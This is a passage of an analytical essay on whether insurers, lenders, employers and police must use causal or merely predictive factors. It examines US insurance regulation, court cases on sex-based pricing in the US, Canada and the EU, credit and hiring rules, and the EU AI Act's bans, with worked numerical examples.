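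Home insurers often model wind, fire and theft separately, and the data used for each should make sense for that type of loss. This is why the commissioners would question murder or theft data as a predictor of wind damage. Crime does not weaken roofs, but suppose high-crime districts had older houses and landlords who put off repairs. An insurer could then give a rational explanation for using crime figures, and the reviewer would naturally ask why it did not use the age of the roof instead. The explanation would point to a better variable, but the white paper does not require the insurer to switch to it.

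Insurers also have to explain the direction of each effect, which can be difficult because the direction may reverse when the model accounts for other factors. Taken alone, a characteristic might go with costs 30% below average, yet go with costs 25% above average after that adjustment. This can happen legitimately. If owners of a certain car were mostly experienced drivers, they might make few claims overall but more than equally experienced drivers of other cars. The commissioners regard such a reversal as a reason for questions. An insurer could not justify the model's higher charge for this car by explaining why the car is safe.

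If the insurer cannot offer an explanation, the white paper says only that "greater scrutiny may be appropriate" and does not tell regulators to reject the factor. The commissioners also left open how important causality is compared with correlation, listing it among the topics on which the NAIC might issue guidance later.

### From optional question to standard paperwork

The white paper ranks each item by how early in a review a regulator is likely to need it. Level 1 items are needed to begin the review, and level 4 items are for the most serious concerns. The explanation for each variable is at level 3, so a reviewer would typically ask for it only if earlier answers had left concerns unresolved. Level 2 includes a more general request for a narrative about how the factors in the price list relate to the risk of loss.

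The NAIC (2025) has since given the explanation higher priority in a draft of its *Model Review Manual*. The draft includes checklists of the documents that a state should collect before asking NAIC staff to review a model. They list a rational explanation for every variable as "essential information" for generalised linear models, and also treat it as essential for models built from decision trees and for penalised regression, a method that shrinks weakly supported effects towards zero or another starting value.

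The checklist for neural networks has no such item. Insurers must instead provide charts of how much each input moved the prediction or, if the network takes photographs as input, images marking the areas that influenced it most. They must also state whether a person could reproduce the network's answer from a list of objective criteria, and how customers can appeal. The difference has a practical reason, since a network that grades roofs from aerial photographs takes in thousands of pixels and nobody can explain each one. The insurer would presumably have to explain the roof grade if it then used the grade as a variable in an ordinary pricing model. But the omission is awkward when a network takes in ordinary facts about customers, because insurers would have the lightest duty to explain inputs for the models that are hardest to understand.

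The task force adopted the manual in autumn 2025, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025). The NAIC circulated a revised set of checklists along with the comments it had received, so the final checklists may differ in detail from the draft.

Under the draft, the staff concentrate their reviews on the 20 largest insurance groups and on outside vendors that operate in at least ten states. They do not recommend that a state accept or reject any factor, and they do not test whether a factor correlates with a trait such as race. Their reports go only to regulators, so a driver who wants to know why credit affects the premium would have to rely on whatever the insurer discloses in its public filing.

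### Does this bring in causation without a vote?

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade association, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, have objected that asking insurers for a rational explanation introduces a causation requirement without legislation. If state law requires only that prices match costs, it is fair to ask where regulators get the authority to ask for more.

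Formally, the commissioners' white paper does not require insurers to explain a well-supported factor. The commissioners state in it that nothing in the paper could change the legal standards for approving rates, and that its only purpose is to help officials check compliance with existing law.

In practice, the line between guidance and requirement is less clear. Some states require an insurer to wait for approval before it uses new rates. An official there who withholds approval until the explanation arrives delays the insurer, whatever the status of the guidance. An insurer may drop an odd but accurate variable to avoid months of questions. Once the explanation is on the list of essential documents, insurers have even more reason to treat it as compulsory. So the objection is partly justified as a complaint about procedure.

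It is weaker as a complaint about causation. The commissioners do use causal language, for instance when they ask how a factor bears on behaviour "that would lead to a difference in risk of loss". But the factor only has to be connected with that behaviour, so it need not be a cause of the loss. Our insurer could meet this requirement by explaining that people who are careless with money tend to be careless with cars, even though the causal restriction would exclude credit records.

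The American Academy of Actuaries viewed rational explanations more favorably than the trade association did. Its 2022 brief found merit in them as a bridge between correlation and proof, but asked for clear criteria for judging them. Two years later, the Academy's casualty council resisted adding the phrase "rational explanation" to ASOP No. 12, partly because no law or settled practice yet defined it. Both documents raise the problem that two reasonable officials could hear the same explanation and disagree about whether it was rational.

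The Academy also considered a statistical alternative, under which a factor would qualify if its correlation with losses exceeded a fixed threshold. Regulators could apply this test consistently, but the threshold would be arbitrary. The test could also miss real effects, because the usual measure of correlation is designed to detect relationships that run in one direction. The Academy gives the example of a plant that grows better with more water until the water starts to kill it. Driver age may pose the same problem. If both the youngest and the oldest drivers crash more than those in between, the correlation between age and crashes could be close to zero even though age is very informative.

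### Colorado's direct-cause clause

Colorado's legislators came closest to asking insurers for more than an explanation. Senate Bill 21-169 included a clause about a "direct causal relationship" when they introduced it on 2 March 2021, but the version the governor signed on 6 July did not.

The Academy objected that insurers could not comply with the clause. Actuaries have standard techniques for measuring correlation but no universally accepted way to establish causation in risk classification. When a 17-year-old loses control of a car on a rainy night, the darkness, the rain and the driver's inexperience may all have contributed. Each correlates with claims across many crashes, but a predictive model cannot show that any one of them is itself a cause. The Academy reasoned that if even driving experience might fail the clause's test, the clause could in practice rule out all outside data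 and predictive models.

This argument probably overstates the difficulty for well-known factors. The Academy's own brief mentions natural experiments, in which events outside the researchers' control create something close to a trial. If a state raised its minimum driving age, for example, researchers could compare drivers of the same age who had been driving for different lengths of time. The argument is much stronger for the hundreds or thousands of variables in a modern model, because researchers won't find a natural experiment for each one. A causal clause would therefore favour factors that researchers have had decades to study, whether or not they are fairer than new ones.

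The enacted law defines unfair discrimination by its results. Using outside data, or an algorithm that relies on them, counts as unfair discrimination if the data or algorithm correlates with race, sex, disability or another protected trait and leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for a group defined by that trait. The outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and underwriting costs.

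Suppose that drivers from one ethnic group more often have bad credit, so they more often pay our insurer's extra $480. Under the original clause, the commissioner could have restricted credit data if the insurer's use of them discriminated unfairly and credit did not directly cause losses. Under the enacted law, the insurer has a defence if people with bad credit cost it $480 more. If it charged them $700 more, the excess would be hard to defend. The test now compares the price difference with the difference in losses, and no longer considers what causes the losses. The word "reasonable" leaves the commissioner some room to object even when the two differences match, but the law does not specify how much.

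The legislature left the details to the commissioner, who writes separate regulations for each type of insurance. The first, for life insurers, took effect in November 2023. It requires them to set up a governance and risk-management system for outside data and algorithms, with board oversight, written policies and testing for unfair discrimination. In 2025 the state extended these duties to private car insurers and health insurers. The regulations don't require insurers to prove that a factor causes losses.

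### New York's circular

New York's Department of Financial Services took a more demanding position without a new statute. In July 2024 it issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, on the use of artificial intelligence and outside consumer data in pricing and underwriting (deciding whether to insure someone and on what terms). In a circular, the department explains how it interprets existing laws, so insurers could make the same complaint about this one that NAMIC made about the white paper.

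The department expects insurers to show that the relationship between a variable and the risk is clear, empirical, statistically significant, rational and not unfairly discriminatory. To meet this expectation, an insurer must both pass the correlation test of the 2005 actuarial standard and give the explanation that the commissioners wanted, but it need not show that the variable causes the risk.

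The circular also describes a three-step assessment. The insurer first checks whether its data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation for the difference. If there is one, the insurer must still search for an alternative variable or method that would meet its needs with a smaller adverse effect.

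The last step can lead an insurer to use factors closer to the causes of claims, even though it doesn't require causal factors. If credit records predict claims because they reflect carelessness, an in-car device that records hard braking may predict claims as well, and may disadvantage groups with poor access to credit less. Our insurer would then have to consider the device. Its decisions would end up based more closely on the conduct that leads to crashes, but only because a less discriminatory option existed. If the insurer found no such option, it could keep using credit records.

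### California's ranked list

In most states, a car insurer may use any factor that tracks cost unless a law forbids it. In California, under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, a car insurer may use only the factors that the law names and those that the insurance commissioner adds by regulation. The law names three, in decreasing order of importance: the driver's safety record, miles driven each year and years of driving experience. Any factor that the commissioner adds must have a "substantial relationship" to the risk of loss, and it ranks below these three.

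The ranking controls how much each factor may count as well as whether an insurer may use it. In our example, credit changes the premium by $480 for drivers with the same mileage, while mileage changes it by $400 for drivers with the same credit record. California's car insurers cannot use credit records because the commissioner has not added them to the list. If the commissioner did, the insurer would have to reduce the effect of credit until it counted for less than mileage and driving experience. The commissioner can also remove factors from the list, and removed gender with effect from 2019.

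A "substantial relationship" need not be causal, and the law is far from the causal restriction. Of the three factors it names, miles driven and experience would probably pass the any-cause test, but the safety record, which it ranks first, would mostly fail, as past claims do.

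## How have courts treated group averages in insurance?

Insurance regulators usually accept a pricing factor that tracks cost. Using it can still violate discrimination law if it is a protected trait, such as sex, for which the law limits unequal treatment. Three leading disputes, from the United States, Canada and the European Union, tested how far an accurate group average could justify a higher price. In each, one group cost more on average, but the reasons were uncertain.

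### Women's pensions in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a pension scheme for about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees. Mortality tables and its own records showed that the women would live a few years longer on average, so their pensions would cost more. The department therefore required women to contribute 14.84% more than men on the same salary for the same monthly pension.

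Marie Manhart and other employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of sex. In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that requiring women to make higher pension contributions than men was unlawful. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, accepted that women live longer on average. But many women die younger than the average man, and those women were paying extra for years of pension they would never collect. Stevens reasoned that because the Act protects individuals, even a "true generalization about the class" could not justify treating a woman worse when it did not apply to her.

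The department replied that nobody could tell in advance which women would die early, so without the surcharge men would subsidise women. Stevens answered that group insurance always involves such subsidies. Healthy workers subsidise the medical care of sick ones, and unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones. He thought only habit made one subsidy seem less fair than another.

On its own, the argument about individuals would rule out almost every premium, but the Court did not go that far. It objected to this average because the employer had grouped people by sex, which Congress had forbidden. Stevens pointed out that actuaries could surely find differences in life expectancy between races too, and that nobody would read the Act as allowing employers to reduce take-home pay for that reason.

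The opinion discusses causes only briefly. Stevens suggested that much of the gap in lifespan might be due to men smoking more, and the department had not based contributions on smoking. Even if the whole gap had been proven genetic, the surcharge would presumably still have been unlawful, since the department would still have been charging women more because of their sex.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, who dissented on this point, argued that the uncertainty about causes made sex useful to actuaries, as a proxy for all the unknown reasons, biological or cultural, why women live longer.

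The ruling applied only to employers. Stevens left them free to set aside equal sums for each worker and let retirees buy whatever pension they could get on the open market, where insurers could still offer women less per month. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court held that an employer could not offer women smaller monthly pensions than men for the same contributions, even through outside insurers. The ordinary state rate standard still mostly governs individual policies bought outside work, but the Affordable Care Act has barred sex-based premiums in individual and small-group health insurance since 2014.

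### Young men's car insurance in Ontario

In 1983 Michael Bates complained that Zurich Insurance charged him more for car insurance than it would have charged a young single woman with the same driving record, or a driver over 25. Ontario's Human Rights Code generally prohibited this kind of difference but allowed insurers to distinguish by age, sex or marital status on "reasonable and bona fide grounds". Nobody disputed that Zurich had acted in good faith, so the case depended on whether its grounds were reasonable.

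A board of inquiry decided for Bates because Zurich had not shown that giving up these factors would undermine the essence of its business. Two Ontario courts disagreed, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld their decision in *Ontario Human Rights Commission v. Zurich Insurance Company* (1992). According to the summary in the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Discriminatory auto insurance rates allowed for bona fide reasons*, Justice John Sopinka's majority required that the insurer be following a sound and accepted insurance practice and that there be no practical alternative.

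Zurich met the first condition with statistics showing that young male drivers had proportionately more accidents than other drivers, and more serious ones. Sopinka did not think this was enough, because allowing discrimination based on averages alone would perpetuate stereotypes. But Zurich also met the second condition. Ontario's insurance regulator required companies to report their losses by certain criteria. In 1983 nobody had the data to set prices by other, non-discriminatory criteria, and the majority thought it unreasonable to make an insurer guess.

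The majority did not require proof that youth, sex or marital status caused accidents, but Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé did. In her dissent, she said the distinction had to rest on a "rational, that is a causal, connection" with the risk. She found no such connection because insurers had never isolated the effects of age, sex and marital status in their statistics. In her view, they had relied on myth and stereotype instead. Her use of "rational" was much stricter than the American insurance commissioners' later one.

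Those effects are hard to isolate. Suppose young men and young women are equally careful, but 75% of the men and 25% of the women are high-mileage drivers. At our hypothetical insurer, 12% of high-mileage drivers and 8% of low-mileage drivers make a claim, so 11% of the men and 9% of the women do. If the insurer knows only their sex, it charges men $1,100 and women $900. Among drivers with the same mileage, men and women have the same claim rate.

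That result shows that the insurer should ask about mileage, but sex may still affect claims. If something about being a young man in that society leads people to drive more, then sex affects claims through mileage, and the comparison hides this effect by holding mileage fixed. A judge who asks for a causal connection would have to choose between the direct-cause test, which sex fails here, and the any-cause test, which it might pass.

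L'Heureux-Dubé also thought Zurich had a reasonable alternative, because it already priced insurance for drivers over 25 by accident record and distance driven. Past accidents mostly fail the any-cause test too, so they are an odd replacement for a factor she rejected as non-causal. Her position makes sense if only distinctions based on protected traits need a causal justification.

Justice Beverley McLachlin accepted the majority's test but thought Zurich had failed it. The insurer had to prove that no practical alternative existed, and it could not because it had never collected the necessary data. She warned that a lack of evidence about alternatives does not show that there are none. This seems the strongest objection to the majority's decision. If insurers record only the factors they already use, they will never have the figures to support any others, and the majority's test gives them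 little reason to start collecting those figures.

The majority did try to set a limit. In *Human rights issues in insurance*, the Ontario Human Rights Commission, which had brought the appeal, notes that the Court found that meaningful statistics take three years to gather and said the industry "must strive" to stop using protected traits. Yet *Proxy discrimination* (2024), in the magazine *Plans & Trusts*, still describes it as generally accepted that Ontario's car insurers may charge more to drivers who are under 25, male or single. The majority had tolerated the practice for lack of better data, but it set no deadline, and the practice has continued for more than 30 years.

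Ontario's insurance regulator was stricter in 1997, when an insurer proposed to price car insurance using credit card ownership, bankruptcy, and stability of employment and residence. The regulator declined to approve the plan and scheduled a hearing, and the insurer withdrew. In its report, the regulator treated "causality" as one sign of a reasonable system and explained that customers should be able to work out how their driving affects their premium. This mainly requires that drivers can understand and influence their premiums. A factor could fail that test and still be causal, because a habit could cause accidents without the driver suspecting it.

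### Unisex premiums in the European Union

A 2004 EU directive on equal treatment in goods and services prohibited insurers from charging men and women different premiums or paying them different benefits under contracts made after 21 December 2007. But it let member states keep proportionate differences where accurate data showed that sex was a "determining factor" in the risk. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exemption was valid.

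Before the Court ruled, Juliane Kokott, one of its advocates general, gave it a non-binding opinion. The parties had cited women's longer lives, men's more frequent serious road accidents and, for health insurance, women's greater use of medical services. Kokott (2010), in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, accepted that insurers may assess risks by group, because precise forecasts for individuals are difficult or impossible, but said they may not use sex to form the groups.

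An insurer that charges a woman more because she is a woman discriminates against her directly. Kokott's main argument was that, apart from measures to help a disadvantaged group, the law could allow this only if it was established with certainty that relevant differences between men and women made it necessary. Statistics on lifespan and accidents could not establish this, because they showed only that the risks were associated with sex. Work, diet, smoking, drug use, exercise and family life also affect how long people live, and changing social roles had made it harder to link these factors to either sex.

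On this view, sex was a "substitute criterion" for features that insurers found harder to record. Kokott accepted that checking people's habits would be more complicated and that habits change over time, but she did not think that convenience or the prospect of higher premiums for some customers justified discrimination. She expected lower premiums for the other sex to balance those increases. However, Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization* cites a German newspaper report from January 2013 that insurance had become "more expensive for all".

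Kokott's list of other influences on lifespan shows that sex is a crude predictor, but a trait can be a cause even when many other things matter. Sex could also act through some of the habits she listed, as in the mileage example. So her evidence shows that nobody had proved how much of the difference was due to sex, but not that sex had no effect.

Kokott's second argument did not depend on causes. She said that the Council, which represents the member states' governments and had adopted the directive, could not have allowed insurers to use race, for example by varying health insurance premiums with skin colour because of different risks of skin cancer. She then argued that sex deserves the same protection as race, since it is inseparable from the person and beyond their control, and unlike age it does not naturally change. She would have rejected the skin-colour premium even though the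 difference in risk has a plausible biological mechanism, in that pigment protects skin from sunlight.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), struck down the exemption without adopting either argument. It started from the principle that the law must treat comparable situations alike. The Council argued that men and women were not comparable where their insured risks differed. The Court replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the legislation. The purpose of this directive was to introduce equal premiums, so men and women were comparable under it.

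The legislature could have phased in the rule or allowed limited, temporary exceptions. But it only required member states to review the exemption after five years and set no end date. The Court held that an exemption that could last indefinitely worked against the directive's aim, and declared it invalid from 21 December 2012. The Court did not decide whether sex caused differences in risk, or whether an accurate correlation could justify a difference in price.

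The ruling depended on this directive, so it did not extend to other factors or other kinds of insurance. In its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the European Commission concluded that insurers could still use age and disability. It also concluded that workplace pensions, which a different directive governs, could still pay men and women different benefits if actuarial data justified the difference. This is nearly the reverse of American law, under which *Manhart* and *Norris* require equal treatment in workplace pensions but do not apply to much private insurance.

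The guidelines come closer to a causal test for factors correlated with sex, which insurers may use if they are "true risk factors in their own right". The Commission's example is engine size, which a car insurer may use even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. The insurer may not use a driver's height or weight.

One way to apply this rule is to check whether a factor still predicts claims among men alone and among women alone. Suppose our insurer is barred from using sex and charges by height instead. If 90% of tall drivers and 10% of short drivers are men, and height has no other connection with claims, the claim rates are 10.8% and 9.2%. Tall drivers would pay $1,080 and short ones $920, which restores $160 of the forbidden $200 difference. Height fails the check because tall men claim no more often than short men, and the same is true of women. Engine size would pass if men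 with powerful cars claimed more often than other men. So would a credit record that helped identify careless drivers of each sex, even if debt caused no accidents. The check therefore excludes stand-ins for sex but allows other factors that predict claims without causing them.

The Court later moved towards Kokott's main argument. In *X*, a 2014 Finnish case, a man injured at work had received a smaller lump sum than a woman of his age would have, because the law assumed that men have fewer years left to live. The Court ruled against this use of average life expectancy in statutory accident benefits, reasoning that general statistics do not make it certain that a particular woman will outlive a comparable man. As in *Manhart*, the objection is to drawing conclusions about an individual from a group average, and it would apply even if sex had caused the whole difference between the averages.

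### Would proof of a cause have changed the results?

The table shows how each opinion would probably have been affected if scientists had proved beforehand that sex itself caused part of each difference in cost.

| Opinion | Main ground | Would proof of a cause have mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| *Manhart*, majority | The law forbids employers to group workers by sex | No |
| *Zurich*, majority | Accepted practice and no practical alternative | No, Zurich won without it |
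| *Zurich*, L'Heureux-Dubé | No causal connection, and an alternative existed | Yes, though the alternative might still have decided the case |
| *Zurich*, McLachlin | The insurer had not ruled out alternatives | Probably not |
| *Test-Achats*, Kokott | No certainty about differences, and sex deserves the same protection as race | Unclear, because her two arguments conflict |
| *Test-Achats*, Court | An unlimited exception contradicted the directive's aim | No |

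None of the binding decisions rejected a correlate of risk because it was not a cause. L'Heureux-Dubé came closest to doing so, but she was in the minority. Kokott's demand for certainty also supports rejecting such correlates, but her comparison with race would exclude some causes as well.

The treatment of pregnancy shows how far anti-discrimination law can depart from the causal restriction. The medical costs of pregnancy arise only for women, so this difference in cost between the sexes has as clear a causal basis as any. The 2004 directive nevertheless prohibits insurers from passing these costs on to women through higher premiums, so men help to pay them. A rule that required only a causal link would let insurers charge women the full amount.

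In other cases the causal restriction would go further than the courts did. The careful driver whose credit record suffered during an illness has no claim under the reasoning of *Manhart* or *Test-Achats*, because the insurer did not price by sex. The driver might show that using credit records disadvantages a protected group, but that would be a different complaint. The causal restriction would let the driver object simply because bad credit does not cause crashes.

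## What do rules on credit, hiring and policing require?

Lenders, employers and police forces work under different rules from insurers, and few of those rules mention causes. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is the official document that comes closest to a causal restriction for all three groups.

### The Blueprint's two routes to relevance

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted the data in an automated system to be relevant to its task, and gave developers two ways to show this. They could cite research demonstrating the data's "causal influence", or justify the data more generally by "a reasonable expectation of usefulness". They could not rely solely on its "historical connection to the outcome".

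The second route makes the first one optional because it is the story test again. The German furniture shop's use of email addresses could pass that test, and a developer with a plausible story has no reason to pay for causal research.

The ban on relying solely on history still excludes patterns that a lender can't explain. Suppose a lender found that applicants with an even number of letters in their surname defaulted less often, but didn't know why. It would have only the historical connection to rely on, and checking the pattern against more old loans would only add more evidence of the same kind.

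The office also wanted developers to document why each input was appropriate. But if a system generates very large numbers of variables from raw data, the office would accept a general description of how it generates them. Developers would therefore not have to justify each input for the models where that is hardest, much as they don't for neural networks in the insurance commissioners' draft checklists.

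The paper was never binding. According to a notice at the front, it is not US government policy and does not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement. It is now in the online archive of the Biden White House. The binding rules are narrower and mostly older.

### Credit scores and the reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B, which defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system.

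To qualify, a lender must build the system by comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. It must design the system for a legitimate business purpose such as reducing bad debts, validate it by accepted statistical methods and recheck it periodically. None of these conditions concerns *why* a factor predicts default, so a model like the furniture shop's could probably meet them.

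Lenders do not have to use a qualifying system, but those that do may treat age as a predictor, as long as it does not count against anyone aged 62 or over. A loan officer who relies on judgement may consider age only to work out something that bears on creditworthiness, such as whether a borrower will retire before the loan ends. Under Regulation B, the loan officer therefore needs a reason connected with repayment to consider age, but a lender with good enough statistics does not.

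An American lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the actual reasons even if their relationship to creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant", and gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under these rules, if the furniture shop refused a customer credit because of their email provider, it would have to list "email provider" as a reason but would not have to explain why it mattered.

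The commentary therefore covers the use of factors with no obvious bearing on repayment, and requires lenders to disclose them. Disclosure may embarrass a lender into dropping a strange factor. It also lets applicants correct mistakes, if the stated reasons are the real ones.

The CFPB has since withdrawn some of its guidance on these notices. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders using complex algorithms must also give specific and accurate reasons. A second circular warned lenders not to pick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if it was not the true reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the first circular lapsed on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the second. The bureau explained that it no longer wished to issue guidance documents. *Federal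 Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the bureau did not question the content of the documents it withdrew. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing the circulars did not end it.

The removal of the "effects test" from Regulation B in 2026 matters more for predictive correlates. Under the test, applicants could challenge a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender then had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. If Yahoo email addresses were more common in one ethnic group, for example, the test might have led a lender to ask about income instead.

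On 22 April 2026 the bureau issued a final rule that removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise liability for unequal effects, according to its summary in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The other two main changes concern lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and discouraging people from applying, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The duty to state reasons is not among the changes.

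The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Unless the challengers win, Regulation B gives a lender who does not intend to discriminate no reason to replace a correlate of default with something closer to its cause, however unequal the correlate's effects.

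### Two ways to justify a hiring test

American employment law deals more fully with why a test predicts performance. The power company in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and nobody had shown that they measured the ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that an employer may not use such requirements unless they are related to job performance.

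In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which describe how an employer can show that a hiring test is related to the job. The employer has to show this only if the test has an unequal effect. As a rule of thumb, the agencies considered the effect unequal if a group's pass rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 60% of men and 45% of women passed, the women's rate would be 75% of the men's, and the employer would have to justify the test.

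One way is to show that scores correlate with performance, which the guidelines call criterion-related validity. Suppose a delivery company gives its 200 drivers a questionnaire about their hobbies and compares the answers with their performance ratings. The guidelines generally require a correlation that would arise by chance no more than one time in 20. With 200 drivers, any correlation above about 0.14 meets that standard, so a correlation of 0.2 would pass even though it accounts for only 4% of the variation in ratings. With 10,000 drivers, a correlation of 0.02 could pass, though the agencies also expected employers to consider how strong and useful the relationship was.

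The other main way, content validity, is to show that the test is a representative sample of the work. The delivery company could ask applicants to drive a van through traffic and park it. It would not need a correlation, because the applicants would be doing part of the job. This method comes much closer to the any-cause test. The driving test measures driving skill, and more skill makes a better driver, whereas taking up a different hobby presumably would not. But the guidelines do not accept this method for traits such as intelligence, personality or leadership, which an employer can only infer from a test. A third method, construct validity, covers those traits and requires evidence that the test measures the trait and that the trait matters in the job.

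Machine-learning tools usually depend on the first method, because they look for whatever correlates with success among past employees. In *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017), written as the opinion of an imaginary court, James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich proposed a stricter rule. If a hiring model has unequal effects, the employer would have to explain why the model works, not just show that its scores correlate with job performance. Without that explanation, the model may be predicting performance only by indirectly detecting a protected trait.

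Invented figures show how this could happen. A company employs 500 people from group A and 500 from group B. Supervisors rate 60% of group A and 40% of group B as good workers, perhaps out of prejudice. A model gives a high score to 90% of group A and 10% of group B, but within each group the scores are unrelated to the ratings. Of the 500 high scorers, 450 are from group A and 50 from group B, so 290 (270 plus 20), or 58%, have good ratings, compared with 42% of low scorers. The correlation between scores and ratings is 0.16, which is easily enough to be statistically significant in a workforce of this size, even though the scores provide no information about a worker's rating beyond what group membership provides.

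One reply is that the company could discover this without explaining anything, by comparing workers within each group. Among workers from group A, high and low scorers have good ratings equally often, and the same is true of group B. The same check separated height from engine size in European insurance, and it is more reliable than a story about why a pattern holds. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas warned in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that people tend to accept a model when its patterns match their intuitions, although much of the point of machine learning is to find patterns that intuition misses. An employer that must explain its model may keep a prejudiced pattern because it sounds sensible and drop a fair one because it sounds odd.

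The reply is a good objection to treating an explanation as proof that a model is fair. It is a weaker objection to putting the burden on the employer, because rejected applicants don't have the data to run the check themselves. The check also assumes that the ratings are accurate. If supervisors gave higher ratings, in every group, to people who went drinking with them, a model that detected sociable people would pass. Someone who had to explain the model might notice that it was predicting popularity with supervisors.

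Courts have not adopted the proposal as a general rule, and federal policy has moved away from it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against unequal effects, although workers can still sue. California's new rules on automated decisions also focus on results. Businesses must normally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a person. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they do not have to do so for a tool they use solely to assess ability in admissions or hiring, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

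### A statutory "direct relationship"

Article 23-A of New York's Correction Law generally bars employers from rejecting someone because of a past conviction unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is a "direct relationship" between the offence and the job, defined since 1976 to mean that the nature of the criminal conduct has "a direct bearing on his fitness or ability to perform" one or more of the job's necessary duties.

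Embezzlement is directly relevant to bookkeeping, and drunk driving to delivering parcels. If someone with a drunk-driving conviction applied to be a bookkeeper, the employer could not rely on figures showing that people with convictions lose their jobs more often. Those figures cover convictions in general, whereas the statute requires the employer to consider what this applicant did and what this job involves.

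But the definition does not require a cause. An embezzlement ten years ago, like a past crash, is mainly evidence of how the person behaves. Article 23-A therefore makes the same exception for criminal records that a causal restriction would need to make for past insurance claims.

The employer must also weigh how long ago the offence was, how serious it was, the applicant's age at the time, any evidence of rehabilitation, and the state's policy of encouraging people with convictions to work. A model trained to predict misconduct would use these facts only as far as they improved its predictions. The state's policy could still lead the employer to hire an applicant whose predicted risk was slightly above average.

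The second exception is looser. It applies when hiring the person would involve an unreasonable risk to property or to people's safety or welfare, even if the employer cannot link the offence to a particular duty. In *Arrocha v. Board of Education* (1999), New York's highest court relied on it to uphold the refusal of a teaching licence to a man who had sold cocaine about nine years earlier.

### Europe's limits on social scores and crime prediction

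One of the bans in the European Union's AI Act (2024) covers systems that score people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025) give examples of what the ban covers. In one, a life insurer obtains details of people's spending from a bank and uses them to refuse cover or raise premiums, although these details have no bearing on eligibility for the policy. In another, a welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from facts such as a spouse's nationality or whether the household has an internet connection. The ban allows a car insurer to charge more when a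 telematics device shows dangerous driving, if the increase is proportionate. It also allows ordinary credit scoring based on income, spending and debts.

The Commission's rule sorts facts by the context they come from rather than by whether they are causes, though most supporters of a causal restriction would like its examples. Suppose a supermarket's loyalty-card records show that someone buys a great deal of alcohol, and a car insurer adds this to a score. Heavy drinking does cause crashes, so the fact could pass the any-cause test. But it comes from an unrelated part of the customer's life, so the ban could still apply. Past claims mostly fail the any-cause test, but they come from the insurer's own dealings with the driver, so their context doesn't count against using them.

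The Act also bans using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. Its preamble gives examples of the characteristics covered: nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts "directly linked to a criminal activity".

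Debt is on the list even though it can be a cause of crime. As with benefit fraud, the any-cause test would let investigators use a suspect's debts but not the effects of the crime, such as a transfer of stolen money into the suspect's account. By contrast, the AI Act does not let the police predict crime solely from a profile of debts and other characteristics, but it lets them use a system to help assess a suspect whom the transfer already implicates. In this setting, a fact is "directly linked" if it is evidence of a particular crime, so a reason why someone might commit a crime does not count.

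The word "solely" leaves a gap, since a police force could add one fact about conduct to a profile and claim that it no longer relied on the profile alone. The Commission says the additional facts must be substantial and meaningful. The ban also covers only predictions about people, so in principle it does not apply to a system that forecasts burglaries street by street, although police may use the forecasts to send more officers to the same residents.

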